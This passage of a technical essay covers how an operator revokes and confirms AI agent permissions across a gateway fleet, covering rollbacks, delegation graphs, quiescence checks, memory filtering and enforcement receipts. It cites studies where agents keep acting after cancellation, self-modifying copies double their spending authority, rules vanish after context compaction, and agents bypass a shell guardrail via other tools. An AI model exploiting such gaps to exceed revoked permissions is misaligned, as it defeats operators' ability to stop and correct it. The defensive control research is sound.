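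By step 2, every gateway has already read version 42 and evaluated calls with it, so an instant switch is much less risky than an instant update. If the switch takes 10 seconds to reach every gateway, at most 600 forbidden emails go out in that time. But forbidden emails also go out during step 1. If loading takes 20 minutes, the fleet sends 72,000 of them, which is far too many if the agents are leaking data.

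The operator should therefore write and load prohibitions before an emergency. Each gateway could hold inactive rules, such as one against outbound email and another against payments, and the operator would only have to send the instruction to activate one. The operator also has to practise using each kind of rule, since Cloudflare's kill switch had a good record until engineers applied it to a kind of rule they had never used it on.

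The wait in step 3 also stops the file leak, because no gateway allows unredacted exports until the wait ends, and by then every gateway blocks sending files.

This guarantee is weaker than the consistency that Chait-Roth and colleagues define. Gateway A may refuse an agent's email and gateway B may then accept it, so the agent can detect that an update is in progress. But no agent can combine a new permission with an action that the new version forbids, and the operator doesn't have to put every call in order.

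A task that is still running when the policy changes needs a rule of its own. Computer networks have a related technique called per-packet consistency, in which routers hold both configurations and each packet follows only one of them from start to finish. A gateway could similarly record which version was in force when a task began. However, a task that began under version 41 must not keep sending email for as long as it runs. The gateway should therefore take permissions from the version at the start of the task and prohibitions from the current version:

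allowed = G(start) minus D(now)

In the file example, a task that began under version 1 has permission to export redacted files and to send files. Version 2 forbids sending, even for running tasks, so the task can now only export redacted files. It doesn't gain permission to export unredacted files halfway through. A task can also keep a permission that the operator is merely retiring, such as access to a tool with a newer replacement. If the operator withdraws a permission for safety reasons, it has to record a prohibition, or running tasks will keep the permission.

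### Rolling back

An operator that finds a fault in version 42 may want to roll back to version 41. Rolling back restores outbound email (a permission) and withdraws calendar reads (a revocation), so it is another mixed update. The operator therefore has to withdraw calendar access everywhere and confirm this before restoring email.

Often only one part of the version is faulty. If the calendar rule exposes private appointments, the operator can issue version 43, which keeps the email prohibition and drops the calendar permission. Version 43 only removes permissions, so it doesn't need a later release stage. A tool that automatically restores the last complete version would let the agents send outbound email again, even though only the calendar rule was faulty.

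A rollback needs a new version number even if it restores the old rules exactly. The mail tool now rejects approvals stamped below 42, so if the operator reactivated version 41, the tool would reject every email the rollback was meant to allow. The operator should issue the old rules under a new number and raise the calendar tool's minimum to that number, so that it rejects approvals from version 42.

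Rolling back a policy doesn't undo what agents have already done. Suppose the operator returns from version 2 of the file policy to version 1 after some agents have exported unredacted files. Version 1 lets agents send files outside, so even an atomic rollback would allow those files to leak. This case violates Chait-Roth and colleagues' assumption that an atomic update meets the service's requirements. The operator has to keep the prohibition on sending until it has deleted or isolated the unredacted files.

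A rollback is also slow if the update deleted the data needed to reverse it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a clean-up job meant to remove address ranges awaiting deletion. Its query left the filter's value empty, which the server treated as a request for all customer-owned ranges, and the job began deleting them. It deleted them gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges had gone offline. But for some customers the job had also deleted the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to rebuild these settings on every machine, and the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes.

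Cloudflare plans to deploy such data as snapshots, so that it can restore an earlier one almost instantly. It also plans to halt changes that are unusually fast or broad. A fleet operator can restore earlier policies the same way if it keeps every version complete and unaltered. The operator should also require a second approval for any revocation that covers far more agents than usual, because a revocation with an empty filter could remove permissions from all 12,000 instances.

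Even when the old configuration is intact, recovery takes time. In the Gemini safety filter outage of February 2026, Google Cloud received an automated alert 17 minutes after the errors began. Engineers rolled the change back and added capacity, but full service didn't return until 1 hour and 41 minutes after the alert. An operator that relies on quick rollback to justify instant prohibitions should time its rollbacks in drills, including some without its usual tools. Cloudflare has created backup access routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 of its staff practised using them in April 2026.

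## Work already under way: running tasks, delegated authority and stored memory

Once the last gateway enforces version 42, no agent can get approval for an outbound email, but emails approved earlier may still be waiting in a queue. Agents may also have passed tasks and credentials to other agents, including some outside the fleet. The text of the old rule remains in long sessions and shared memory, where it can lead an agent to do the same harm through a tool that the email rule doesn't cover.

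### Tool calls that continue after a stop

The obvious response is to cancel the affected tasks. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how well this works in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used scripted tools and no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. Khan counted an effect as executed once the tool could no longer take it back, which for an email is when the tool hands it over for delivery.

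In all six frameworks, a tool could still take effect after the caller had seen the run cancelled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate worker thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt. In three frameworks, tools also took effect after the caller had received a timeout report.

Pausing was unreliable too. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but all five let another action from the same step go ahead during the pause. When the run resumed, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated work from before the pause, so one effect happened twice.

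Khan claims only that operators reasonably expect more from a control labelled "cancel" or "pause", not that these are all bugs. His remedy is an external gate that every effect must pass just before it happens. After a cancellation, the gate blocks any further effects from that run. It prevented every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond per write, but it works only if no effect can bypass it. In the example fleet, the minimum policy version at the mail tool partly serves as such a gate, since it rejects queued emails that a gateway approved under version 41.

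### Authority that agents have passed on

A fleet-wide prohibition overrides every permission, so a ban on sending email applies no matter how an agent got permission to send it. Withdrawing authority from a single agent is more complicated. Suppose a malicious web page has taken over the sales coordinator, an agent that assigns work to others. The coordinator had passed its access to customer records to a lookup agent, and the operator now withdraws that delegation. But the billing coordinator had also given the lookup agent this access, and the lookup agent has passed it on to a report writer run by a contractor.

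Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent such delegations as arrows in a graph G. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, called a root. If reach(G) is the set of agents that such paths lead to, withdrawing delegation *e* should remove authority from

reach(G) minus reach(G without *e*)

In the example, the lookup agent and the report writer should both keep their access, because the path through the billing coordinator survives. A system that revoked everything downstream of the sales coordinator would wrongly cut them off. Without the billing coordinator's delegation, both should lose access, but a system that tracked only the operator's own agents would leave the contractor's report writer with access.

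An operator that withdraws several delegations at once needs to calculate their combined effect. Suppose two coordinators have each delegated access to the same agent. If the operator withdraws both delegations but calculates the effect of each separately, the other delegation is still in force in each calculation, so no agent loses access. Liu and colleagues found agents shared in this way in 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input they ran in LangGraph.

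The formula assumes that one delegation is enough. If the company requires both coordinators to approve access, an agent should lose access when either approval is withdrawn. The formula also determines only which agents may continue, not whether work that began under the withdrawn authority is still running.

### How to tell that a revoked authority has no effects left

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses that problem with a property called *root-scoped quiescence*. A root is an original grant of authority, such as the operator's approval of a sales campaign. It is quiescent when all new effects under its authority are blocked and every relevant effect that got through before the block is on record. Agents may keep working under other roots.

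The usual signs that a task has stopped don't establish quiescence.

| What the operator observes | What may still have effects |
|---|---|
| The agent acknowledged a cancellation | Its sub-agents and queued messages |
| Its process exited | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials it created |
| The operator revoked its token | Credentials derived from the token, and requests a service has already accepted |
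| Every system reports that it has no work left | A message travelling between two of them |

Zhu and Wang's method requires a complete list of the systems that the root's work could reach, including every *sink*, a place where an effect becomes final. The mail tool is one. The method then works as follows:

1. The operator records a *cut*, which retires the root's current epoch, a number that works much like a policy version. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under that epoch. The same step freezes a list of all the handoffs between systems that have already been sent under it.
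2. Each sink installs a *fence* and rejects every later action that relies on the old epoch. Actions that it accepted before the fence still count, even if they came after the cut, but the sink must produce a receipt for each.
3. Each system searches for remaining work under the old epoch. It must show that each item has ended, can have no further effects, has receipts, or has moved to another valid authority. Moving an item requires a fresh authorisation for exactly the same operation, so changing a label isn't enough.
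4. A verifier matches each handoff on the frozen list with one outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. The verifier returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" if it has found live work, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

Step 4 covers work in transit. Suppose a batch of campaign emails leaves the first region's queue at 12:00:04 and the operator makes the cut at 12:00:05. A second later, both regions search their queues and find nothing. The batch reaches the second region at 12:00:07. Both regions reported accurately, but the frozen list contains a handoff with no outcome, so the verifier doesn't return "quiescent". It matches handoffs by identity because, if it only counted them, a duplicate of one could hide the loss of another.

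A closely related problem is *distributed termination detection*, which means determining when a computation spread over many machines has finished. Even if every machine is idle, a message in transit could start one of them again. In Dijkstra and Scholten's 1980 method, a machine started by a message doesn't acknowledge that message until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. When the machine that started the computation is idle and has all its acknowledgements, the computation has finished.

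Quiescence differs from termination in two ways. A revoked root can be quiescent while a shared agent is still busy under another root. A root can also fail to be quiescent when every process is idle, because a scheduled job or stored credential could still produce an effect next week, so the method needs fences at the sinks.

Some services offer no way to list or block their remaining work. From outside, such a service looks the same whether it has no work left or has one delayed job that will run tomorrow. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can give the right verdict in both cases, for much the same reason that a disconnected gateway can't detect whether it has missed a prohibition. The verdict must therefore be "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

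Zhu and Wang tested the method by running 17 cases on a local system with simulated effects. In the most informative cases, a worker process had already scheduled an effect. When the controller only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the effect still went through in both runs. The effect also went through after a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the sink rejected the effect in both runs. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separate checker rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

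These results support the method's logic, particularly the need for the fence. They don't show that existing mail or cloud services could supply the receipts, because no outside provider took part. An operator that runs its own mail tool can fence it, but may have to accept "indeterminate" for work it has handed to a contractor.

### Copies that keep what the original lost

Copying an agent can also copy its authority. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) study agents that rewrite their own code and produce successors. In their example, an agent allowed to spend 100 units creates two successors. Each passes a check that it has no more authority than the original, but together they can spend 200 units.

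Revocation can miss copies in the same way. If the operator revokes the original agent's authority while one of its successors is offline, the successor may return with a stored grant that still appears valid. Restoring an agent from an old backup can also bring back a permission it has lost or a budget it has spent. A fleet whose agents never rewrite themselves has this problem too if its software restores instances from snapshots.

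Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger outside the agents' control, which gives every copy a new identity and records all its ancestors. To revoke an agent and everything descended from it, the operator adds that agent's identifier to a permanent list of cuts. An enforcement point then allows a protected action only if

(the agent and its ancestors) ∩ cuts = ∅

and the agent's own allocation covers the action. The operator doesn't have to find every copy. If a successor comes back online after a week, its ancestors include the revoked original, so its first payment fails. It can continue only with a new grant from an independent source.

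Forking an agent divides its remaining authority among its successors and ends its own authority in the same step. If the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, its successors share at most 70. A restored version counts as a new agent and does not regain its old permissions or spent budget.

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on a small scale. It made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, which covered 32 decisions in two software set-ups. They also connected it to one modified agent from each of two public self-modifying systems.

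### Old rules in a running session

An operator can send the new rule as a message to sessions that still have the old one in context, but agents don't always adjust to it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which a user added to, revised or withdrew an instruction partway through. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions.

The message may also disappear later, when a session grows too long and the software around the model replaces older text with a summary. This is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often it led agents to break rules they had been following. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full text in context, but after one compaction they broke rules in 30% of trials. For a rule against emailing outside the company, the rate rose by 62 percentage points. Chen used very short summaries,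 and longer ones lost fewer rules.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of loss in long programming tasks. Each task had three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. In real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

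The remedy is to put the rule where compaction doesn't remove it. Chen's tests found no loss when rules were in a system message that the software preserved. Reinserting the rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, also brought violations back to zero. These measures matter most for rules that no gateway can check, such as a rule against promising customers a refund in conversation.

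Longer notes may not help agents keep track of facts that change. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested whether agents used the current value of a fact that had changed during a conversation. Accuracy fell from 92% with the full conversation in context to 77% when the agent kept its own limited notes. It fell further in longer conversations, and more room for notes did not measurably help.

### Revoked facts in shared memory

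Many agents also store facts in a memory that lasts beyond one session and other agents can read. Some memory systems keep outdated facts for auditors but mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark prevents agents from acting on those facts.

Researchers loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new one did not. The researchers then asked each system an ordinary question and gave the records it returned to a model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran ten trials for each pairing of nine scenarios with nine models, or 810 trials per system.

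Two memory systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned both the current and the revoked policy and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Models chose the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0. The mem0 figure is for a version with its default filter turned off; with the filter on, models chose no unsafe actions.

The models did badly because they received the text of both policies without the mark. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the combined rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, while removing revoked records before the models read them lowered it to zero. But this filter can remove only what the system has marked. When Shen and colleagues described the policy change in plain text and left the system to work out what it replaced, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios. An operator should therefore mark revoked policies explicitly.

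A second experiment followed the error from one agent to others. An executor carried out a task and wrote its decision in a journal in the shared memory. A reviewer then answered a separate question about what the policy required, and a planner considered the next request. When the executor chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 96.3% of cases. Without the journal, the figure was still 81.7%, because the reviewer's own search returned the revoked policy. So a reviewer that reads the same memory isn't an independent check. When the filter covered every read by all three agents, none chose the unsafe action in any of 810 runs.

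Filtering is much less effective if it starts after an agent has acted on the revoked policy. The agent's journal entry about its decision is a new record that nobody has revoked, so the filter lets it through. When Shen and colleagues saved such entries directly to memory, later agents chose the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs despite the filter. The rate was 7.5% to 12.8% when they used Graphiti to select what to save, mainly because it discarded most of the entries. An operator could reduce this problem by having each journal entry list the records behind the decision, so that revoking a policy also flags the decisions that relied on it.

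A rule enforced at the tool doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acting on a revoked policy in its memory. In a further experiment, agents with a shell and other tools made a dangerous tool call in 17.2% of runs. A guardrail that blocked dangerous shell commands left the rate unchanged, because agents influenced by the revoked policy took actions that the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous. Filtering the memory cut the rate to 2.2%. In the example fleet, a gateway on version 42 blocks outbound email, but an agent with a stored rule that outside vendors may receive customer data could upload the data with a file-sharing tool.

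### Finish, pause, stop or undo

When a new prohibition applies to a task already running, the operator can let the task finish, pause it, stop it, or try to undo what it has done.

| Choice | When it is safer | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | A half-done job is worse than a finished one, and someone has checked the remaining steps | The remaining steps do the harm that the prohibition was meant to prevent |
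| Pause | Nobody yet knows whether this task is part of the problem | Other work waits, or circumstances change before the task resumes |
| Stop | Each further step could do harm, and the completed steps can stand alone | The job stays half done |
| Undo | The effects are reversible and nothing else depends on them yet | The reversal causes new errors |

Stopping a running task is the usual choice in an emergency, but it can leave things worse than finishing the task or never starting it. An agent moving money between two accounts may have debited one and not yet credited the other. An agent replacing a server's access keys may have deleted the old key before installing the new one. For such tasks, the operator should define in advance which steps belong together, so that a stop takes effect between groups. Stopping also wastes work. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) notes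 that aborting a model's reasoning and starting again loses important partial context.

Undoing completed steps is a new task with its own risks. Zhu and Wang keep it separate from revocation and refer to *sagas*, a database technique in which the application has to define actions that compensate for completed steps. The prohibition may have removed the authority these actions need. For example, an agent can't email a correction while outbound email is forbidden.

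The operator can't decide how to handle thousands of tasks one at a time. If one instance in ten is partway through an email job when version 42 arrives, 1,200 tasks are affected, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 40 hours. Each kind of task therefore needs a default, and reviewers should review similar tasks together.

### An agent that has sent 40 of 100 emails

Suppose an agent is telling 100 customers about a price rise that starts on Monday. It sends one email every two seconds. When the mail tool begins to enforce version 42, the job stands as follows:

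- The mail server has confirmed 40 emails.
- The tool has handed over one more and received no reply.
- Four have a gateway's approval and are waiting in the tool's queue.
- The agent hasn't yet requested the other 55.

The mail tool rejects the four in the queue, and the gateway refuses the 55. The operator has to query the mail server about the email without a reply.

Pausing is the best default here. The agent would finish in two minutes, before a person could find out why the operator forbade email and whether this job is affected. At the costs assumed earlier, $10,000 for a forbidden email and $1 for a refused one, sending the last 60 emails risks $600,000 of harm to avoid $60 of refusals. That risk would be justified only if leaving the mailing half-finished were extremely costly.

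If the reviewer finds other customers' data in the emails, the operator should stop the job. Nobody can recall the 40 already sent, so the remaining remedy is for staff to contact the recipients. Staff should write the apology themselves rather than leave it to the agent that caused the leak.

The reviewer may instead find that the leak came from other agents and that this job sends a fixed, harmless text. If each email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the assumed harm, the expected harm is $1 per email, the same as the cost of refusing it. Stopping would also leave 60 customers to discover the price rise on their bills, so finishing is better.

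To let the job finish, the operator has to issue a version 43 that exempts this task, this text and the remaining addresses from the prohibition for ten minutes. Only the agent's own gateway needs the exemption before the job can resume.

Before the agent resumes, the mail tool must have a record of which customers have already received the notice. Otherwise, a framework that repeats the interrupted step could send the first 40 emails again. If the mail server can't confirm what happened to the email without a reply, the operator has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking that a customer doesn't hear about the price rise. For a price notice, a duplicate does less harm. If the messages were payment instructions to a bank, a person should check with the bank before the agent resends one.

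## Confirming that a prohibition is in force everywhere

Several steps described earlier require the operator to know when every gateway has begun enforcing the email prohibition. Until it knows, it can't release calendar reads or tell its customers that the leak has stopped. But the policy source's records show only that an administrator made the change. The operator learns everything else from confirmations, and the earliest ones come from machines that don't check calls.

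### Six stages from a recorded change to a prevented effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu, Yu and Zhang, divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. The paper is about withdrawing an agent's access to a tool, but the stages fit the email prohibition equally well.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The policy source holds version 42 |
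| C1, queued | The sender has saved a message for delivery | Version 42 is waiting to go to the regional stores |
| C2, acknowledged | The receivers have replied that the message arrived | The stores have answered "received" |
| C3, persisted | The receivers have verified the message and saved it | The stores would still hold version 42 after a restart |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt | All 24 gateways refuse outbound email |
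| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden effect went through at any gateway during a stated period | The mail server sent no outbound email in that period |

The revocation is complete for an observation period W only if

C0 holds, and for every gateway g, both C4(g) and C5(g, W) hold.

This condition doesn't include C1 to C3, which help an operator find where an update is stuck but can't establish that it has finished. The proof compares two runs with identical evidence up to C3. In both, the policy source records version 42 and all three regional stores save it. In the first run, every gateway then loads version 42 and refuses every outbound email. In the second, one store can't reach one of its gateways, which keeps version 41 and lets an email out. An observer whose evidence ends at C3 must give the same verdict on both runs, so it can't certify the first as complete without wrongly certifying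 the second.

The proof allows for stronger assumptions, such as that every gateway honours its lease. Under that assumption, the operator can treat the update as complete once the last lease on version 41 has run out, even without receipts. But this relies on the gateways' software working as designed, which is part of what the operator wants to confirm.

### A revocation that arrived and had no effect

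The main experiment reproduced the faulty run on 16 servers in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, and the rest included Keycloak, an open-source identity server that issued the revocations, and two receivers that each passed them on to four gateways. Separate servers created files and database rows when a gateway allowed a call, so the researchers could count these effects without relying on the gateways' own reports.

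In each of 30 blocks, the researchers revoked an agent's access and sent the same 225 calls under three conditions. To create the fault, they used a network rule that stopped receiver B from contacting its four gateways but left every other connection working. Receiver B still received Keycloak's notice, returned a success code and saved the notice.

| Condition | Receiver B | Calls allowed | Effects |
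|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Saved the revocation and got four gateway receipts | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
| Receiver B cut off from its gateways | Saved the revocation and got no receipts | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Connection restored | Got the four missing receipts | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |

In every block with the fault, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect, and a repeat on a second set of 16 servers gave the same totals. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to receiver B's gateways before they started, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that Keycloak recorded the same successful delivery whether those gateways denied or allowed every call.

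Adding another delivery route may not fix this kind of fault. Keycloak can push a revocation or hold it until a receiver polls for it, and both methods worked when the receiver could reach its gateways. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed revocation, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so a later poll won't return it. The repair therefore has to start when a gateway's receipt is missing. A gateway can also catch up after losing any number of notices if it polls for the current policy version instead of undelivered notices and the answer comes from an up-to-date store.

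### The same fault with a working agent

Replaying a fixed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal. The researchers therefore ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that require tools, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as its model. The agent attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: access left active, normal revocation, and a revocation that the receivers saved but the gateways never enforced. Each revocation took place after the agent's first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result.

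Under normal revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of its 20 runs. The gateways denied all of them, and none had an effect. When the revocation stopped at C3, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 runs. All 344 got through, and 145 changed a file or a database.

The number of calls differs because the agent made about two per run after a refusal and about 19 when its calls kept succeeding, so the difference in totals is a poor measure of the size of the risk. The agent also completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, and a more capable or more persistent model might behave differently. The test still shows that an agent choosing its own next steps can do damage through this gap.

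A log without prohibited calls doesn't prove that a gateway is enforcing the prohibition, because agents may not have tried to make any. Five of the 40 runs with a revocation contained no further calls, so they provided no evidence about whether the gateways would have refused one. In the example fleet, agents that have learned that outbound email is forbidden may stop trying to send it. The log of a gateway still on version 41 would then contain no outbound email until an agent tried again.

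### Two predictions that failed

The researchers also hoped to find a delivery method that was reliable and used few messages. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, they compared ten methods, including one that combined push with repairs from neighbouring gateways and a log that any gateway could read. When the operator's path to 20% of the gateways failed, this combination let through 0.877 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.549 for polling a log. It used about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for polling.

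When failures rose to 50%, the combination let through only 1.663 calls but needed 9.501 messages per gateway. The researchers counted this as a failure because it exceeded the limit of 8.1 messages they had set in advance. This would hardly matter to an operator with 24 gateways, where the total is about 228 messages, but it might matter for a much larger fleet.

Credentials that expired after 60 seconds also failed, but because they produced no evidence of any revocation. Leases have the same drawback if an operator relies on them alone, because an auditor can see that a lease should have lapsed but has no receipt from the gateway.

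The other failed prediction was that an allocation weighted by risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. Over 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, the weighted allocation was slightly worse on both measures, with wide uncertainty. On this evidence, an operator has no good reason to confirm the update at some gateways and assume it reached the others.

### What a verdict of "complete" covers

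The paper's monitor, a program that collects evidence and returns a verdict, requires the operator to fix three things before it starts: the list of gateways, the list of calls to watch and the observation period. It then returns one of four verdicts:

- **Complete for the bound** means that every listed gateway has sent a receipt, the period has ended, and the monitor has a record of every listed call being denied without an effect.
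- **Partial enforcement** means that some receipts are missing.
- **Indeterminate evidence** means that all the receipts have arrived but some evidence about effects is missing.
- **Violated** means that a gateway allowed a listed call or an effect went through.

A late receipt can't cancel a violation. The monitor also rejects changes to the list of gateways, so nobody can make 23 receipts out of 24 count as complete by deleting the gateway whose receipt is missing.

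Only one of the eight test cases was complete, and treating C3 as completion gave seven false positives. Waiting for all gateway receipts still gave five false positives. In three of these, an effect had gone through; in one, the observation period was still open; and in one, the evidence about effects was missing. The monitor made no errors, but the researchers had designed the cases around its rules, so this result mostly confirms that the program follows those rules.

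The monitor took about 10.2 seconds to save 10,000 observations of effects, or roughly 1,000 a second. That is fast enough for the example fleet's 60 outbound email attempts a second, but not for all 6,000 guarded calls a second. Saving 24 receipts would take well under a second.

Fixing the lists makes the verdict precise but limits what it covers. An unlisted gateway could still be sending email, and a call outside the list, or one made after the period ends, could still succeed. The agent experiment had the same problem, because nobody could list the agent's later calls before it made them. An operator can't remove these limits, but it can choose lists that leave out less.

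### Collecting the evidence

For the email prohibition, the operator can gather the evidence in five steps:

1. Keep an inventory of every gateway that can reach the mail server.
2. Collect a receipt from each one, with its policy version.
3. Send harmless test emails through each gateway, which it should refuse.
4. Watch the mail server's own records for outbound email.
5. Quarantine any gateway that doesn't answer or fails a test.

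An inventory of gateways taken from deployment records will miss any gateway that someone set up for a trial and forgot. Starting from the mail server is safer, because even a forgotten gateway needs credentials to send anything. The inventory must also stay complete while the operator is checking it. If a 25th gateway starts from an old disk image at 12:00:03, all 24 receipts can arrive while the new gateway runs version 41. The mail server should therefore refuse connections from any gateway that hasn't registered with version 42 or later.

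A receipt that reads only "updated" isn't enough to confirm that a prohibition is in force. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix two vulnerabilities in Cisco security devices. It later warned, in *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025), that several organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum safe version. SecurityWeek reported that agencies had to submit a full inventory of their devices, and that CISA found some devices marked "patched" were still running vulnerable software.

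Each gateway's receipt should list the gateway, the policy version, a fingerprint of the rules and the time they took effect. The fingerprint shows when two gateways report version 42 but hold different files. The process that allows or blocks calls has to issue the receipt, because a separate download process might have fetched rules that the gateway hasn't loaded.

Receipts are another reason to give a rollback a new version number, which *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also requires. If the operator reused 41, an old receipt could be mistaken for a new one.

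The operator should address the test emails to a mailbox that it controls outside the organisation. If a gateway wrongly allows one, the message arrives somewhere harmless and is clear evidence of the fault. A broken gateway that refuses everything would also pass this test, so the operator should pair each test email with a call that version 42 allows, such as an email to a colleague.

One test per gateway can miss a fault inside it. If a gateway runs eight processes and one still uses version 41, a test that goes to a process at random has a seven in eight chance of missing it. The chance that n tests all miss it is

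(7/8)^n

which falls below 1% only at 35 tests. Sending one test directly to each process takes eight. The tests should also use the same kind of account as the agents, and repeat a call that version 41 had approved, or they will miss a cached approval.

To check whether prohibited emails are still being sent, the operator needs a record that the gateways don't write, since a gateway that wrongly allows an email may also log it wrongly. The mail server's record works if no email can leave without an entry. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, the enforcement point logs each approved action before passing it on, and rejects the action if the log entry fails. The mail tool could apply the same rule.

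Writing about stopping agents during safety tests, Lu (2026) recommends in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an independent verifier do this kind of check, with its criteria and records out of reach of both the agents and the software it is checking. Lu also notes that checking a narrow condition can be much easier than doing the agent's task. For example, a verifier can find an outbound email in a server's log without understanding the agent's plan. If the danger is immediate, the operator should issue the stop first and verify afterwards, so that collecting receipts never delays a prohibition.

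### When 23 of 24 gateways reply

The administrator records version 42 at 12:00:00. The operator designed the fleet so that every gateway should enforce a new version within 10 seconds. By 12:00:05, 23 receipts have arrived. Gateway 24 hasn't replied, and it doesn't answer a second request at 12:00:10.

The correct status is partial enforcement, even though a dashboard might report the update as 96% complete. Gateway 24 may have crashed, it may have installed the new version 42 but its confirmation was lost, or it may still be running the old version 41 and passing 2.5 outbound emails a second. Only the last case is dangerous, but the operator can't tell which one has occurred by waiting for a reply.

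The operator should therefore set the mail server to reject gateway 24 and close any connections the gateway already has open. Version 42 forbids outbound email anyway, so if gateway 24 did have the new version, it would lose only internal mail. Its 500 instances can move to the other 23 gateways, which would each take on about 22 instances and 11 more guarded calls a second.

However, some software acts when messages stop arriving. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The operator should check for such triggers and disable them before cutting off all of gateway 24's traffic. Blocking only the route to the mail server avoids most of this risk.

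The quarantine is itself a prohibition, so the operator has to confirm it too. The mail server confirms at 12:00:40 that it has blocked gateway 24, and a test email through that gateway fails. The operator can now state that 23 gateways enforce version 42 and that the mail server accepts nothing from gateway 24, but not yet that all 24 gateways enforce version 42.

The mail server's records show what happened in the meantime. If gateway 24 was on version 41, it could have sent up to 75 emails between 12:00:10, when the rule should have been in force, and 12:00:40. If it did send any, staff have to deal with those emails, and the update stays recorded as violated even if gateway 24 later sends a receipt. If the records contain no outbound email from gateway 24 and a late receipt gives 12:00:03 as the time of enforcement, the only problem was probably that the original receipt went missing.

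After the quarantine, the operator watches for another ten minutes and finds no outbound email. A statistical rule of thumb indicates how much this proves. If no events occur in a period of T seconds, and events happen independently at a steady rate, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

3 / T

For ten minutes, that comes to 0.005 emails a second, the rate at which one ordinary instance sends them. So ten minutes without an email is strong evidence against a whole gateway being out of date, but only just enough to rule out one ordinary instance that has found another way to the mail server. It provides no evidence about a job scheduled for next week.

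Gateway 24 should stay in quarantine until it has reported version 42 and passed the same tests as the other gateways. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced AI agents, similarly calls for verifying containment before agents resume work. Lu adds that a relevant configuration change calls for a new check. In the fleet, such changes would include a new mail tool, a restored backup or a gateway added to the inventory.

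### A rule can be in force and still not work

This evidence can establish that every gateway applies version 42, but not that version 42 blocks what the operator wanted to block. The rule against emailing customer data can be in force everywhere and still fail to keep the data from getting out if agents can upload it instead.

The gap is usually larger for classifiers, which miss some cases even when they are working normally. Consider a new classifier meant to stop a kind of message that the old one always let through. If messages are spread evenly over the gateways, the share it blocks is

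share blocked = share of gateways updated × share of cases the classifier catches

If 23 of 24 gateways have the update and the classifier catches 95% of cases, the fleet blocks about 91% of them. Updating the last gateway raises this to 95%, the limit set by the classifier. The operator needs to report gateway coverage and the classifier's catch rate separately, because updating gateways fixes gaps in coverage, but missed cases require a better classifier or an exact rule.

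Finding out which version of the classifier a server is running takes only one message that the new version blocks and the old one allows. Measuring how well the classifier works takes many messages that it hasn't seen before. If it blocks all 300 messages in a test, the rule of three gives a miss rate of at most about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound holds only if the test messages resemble those that agents and attackers will send, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through.

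### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

US law may soon require some AI companies to confirm that they have carried out a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Department of Homeland Security require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's output, suspend or end users' access, and shut the system down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu introduced the bill with Representative Nathaniel Moran on 23 July. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

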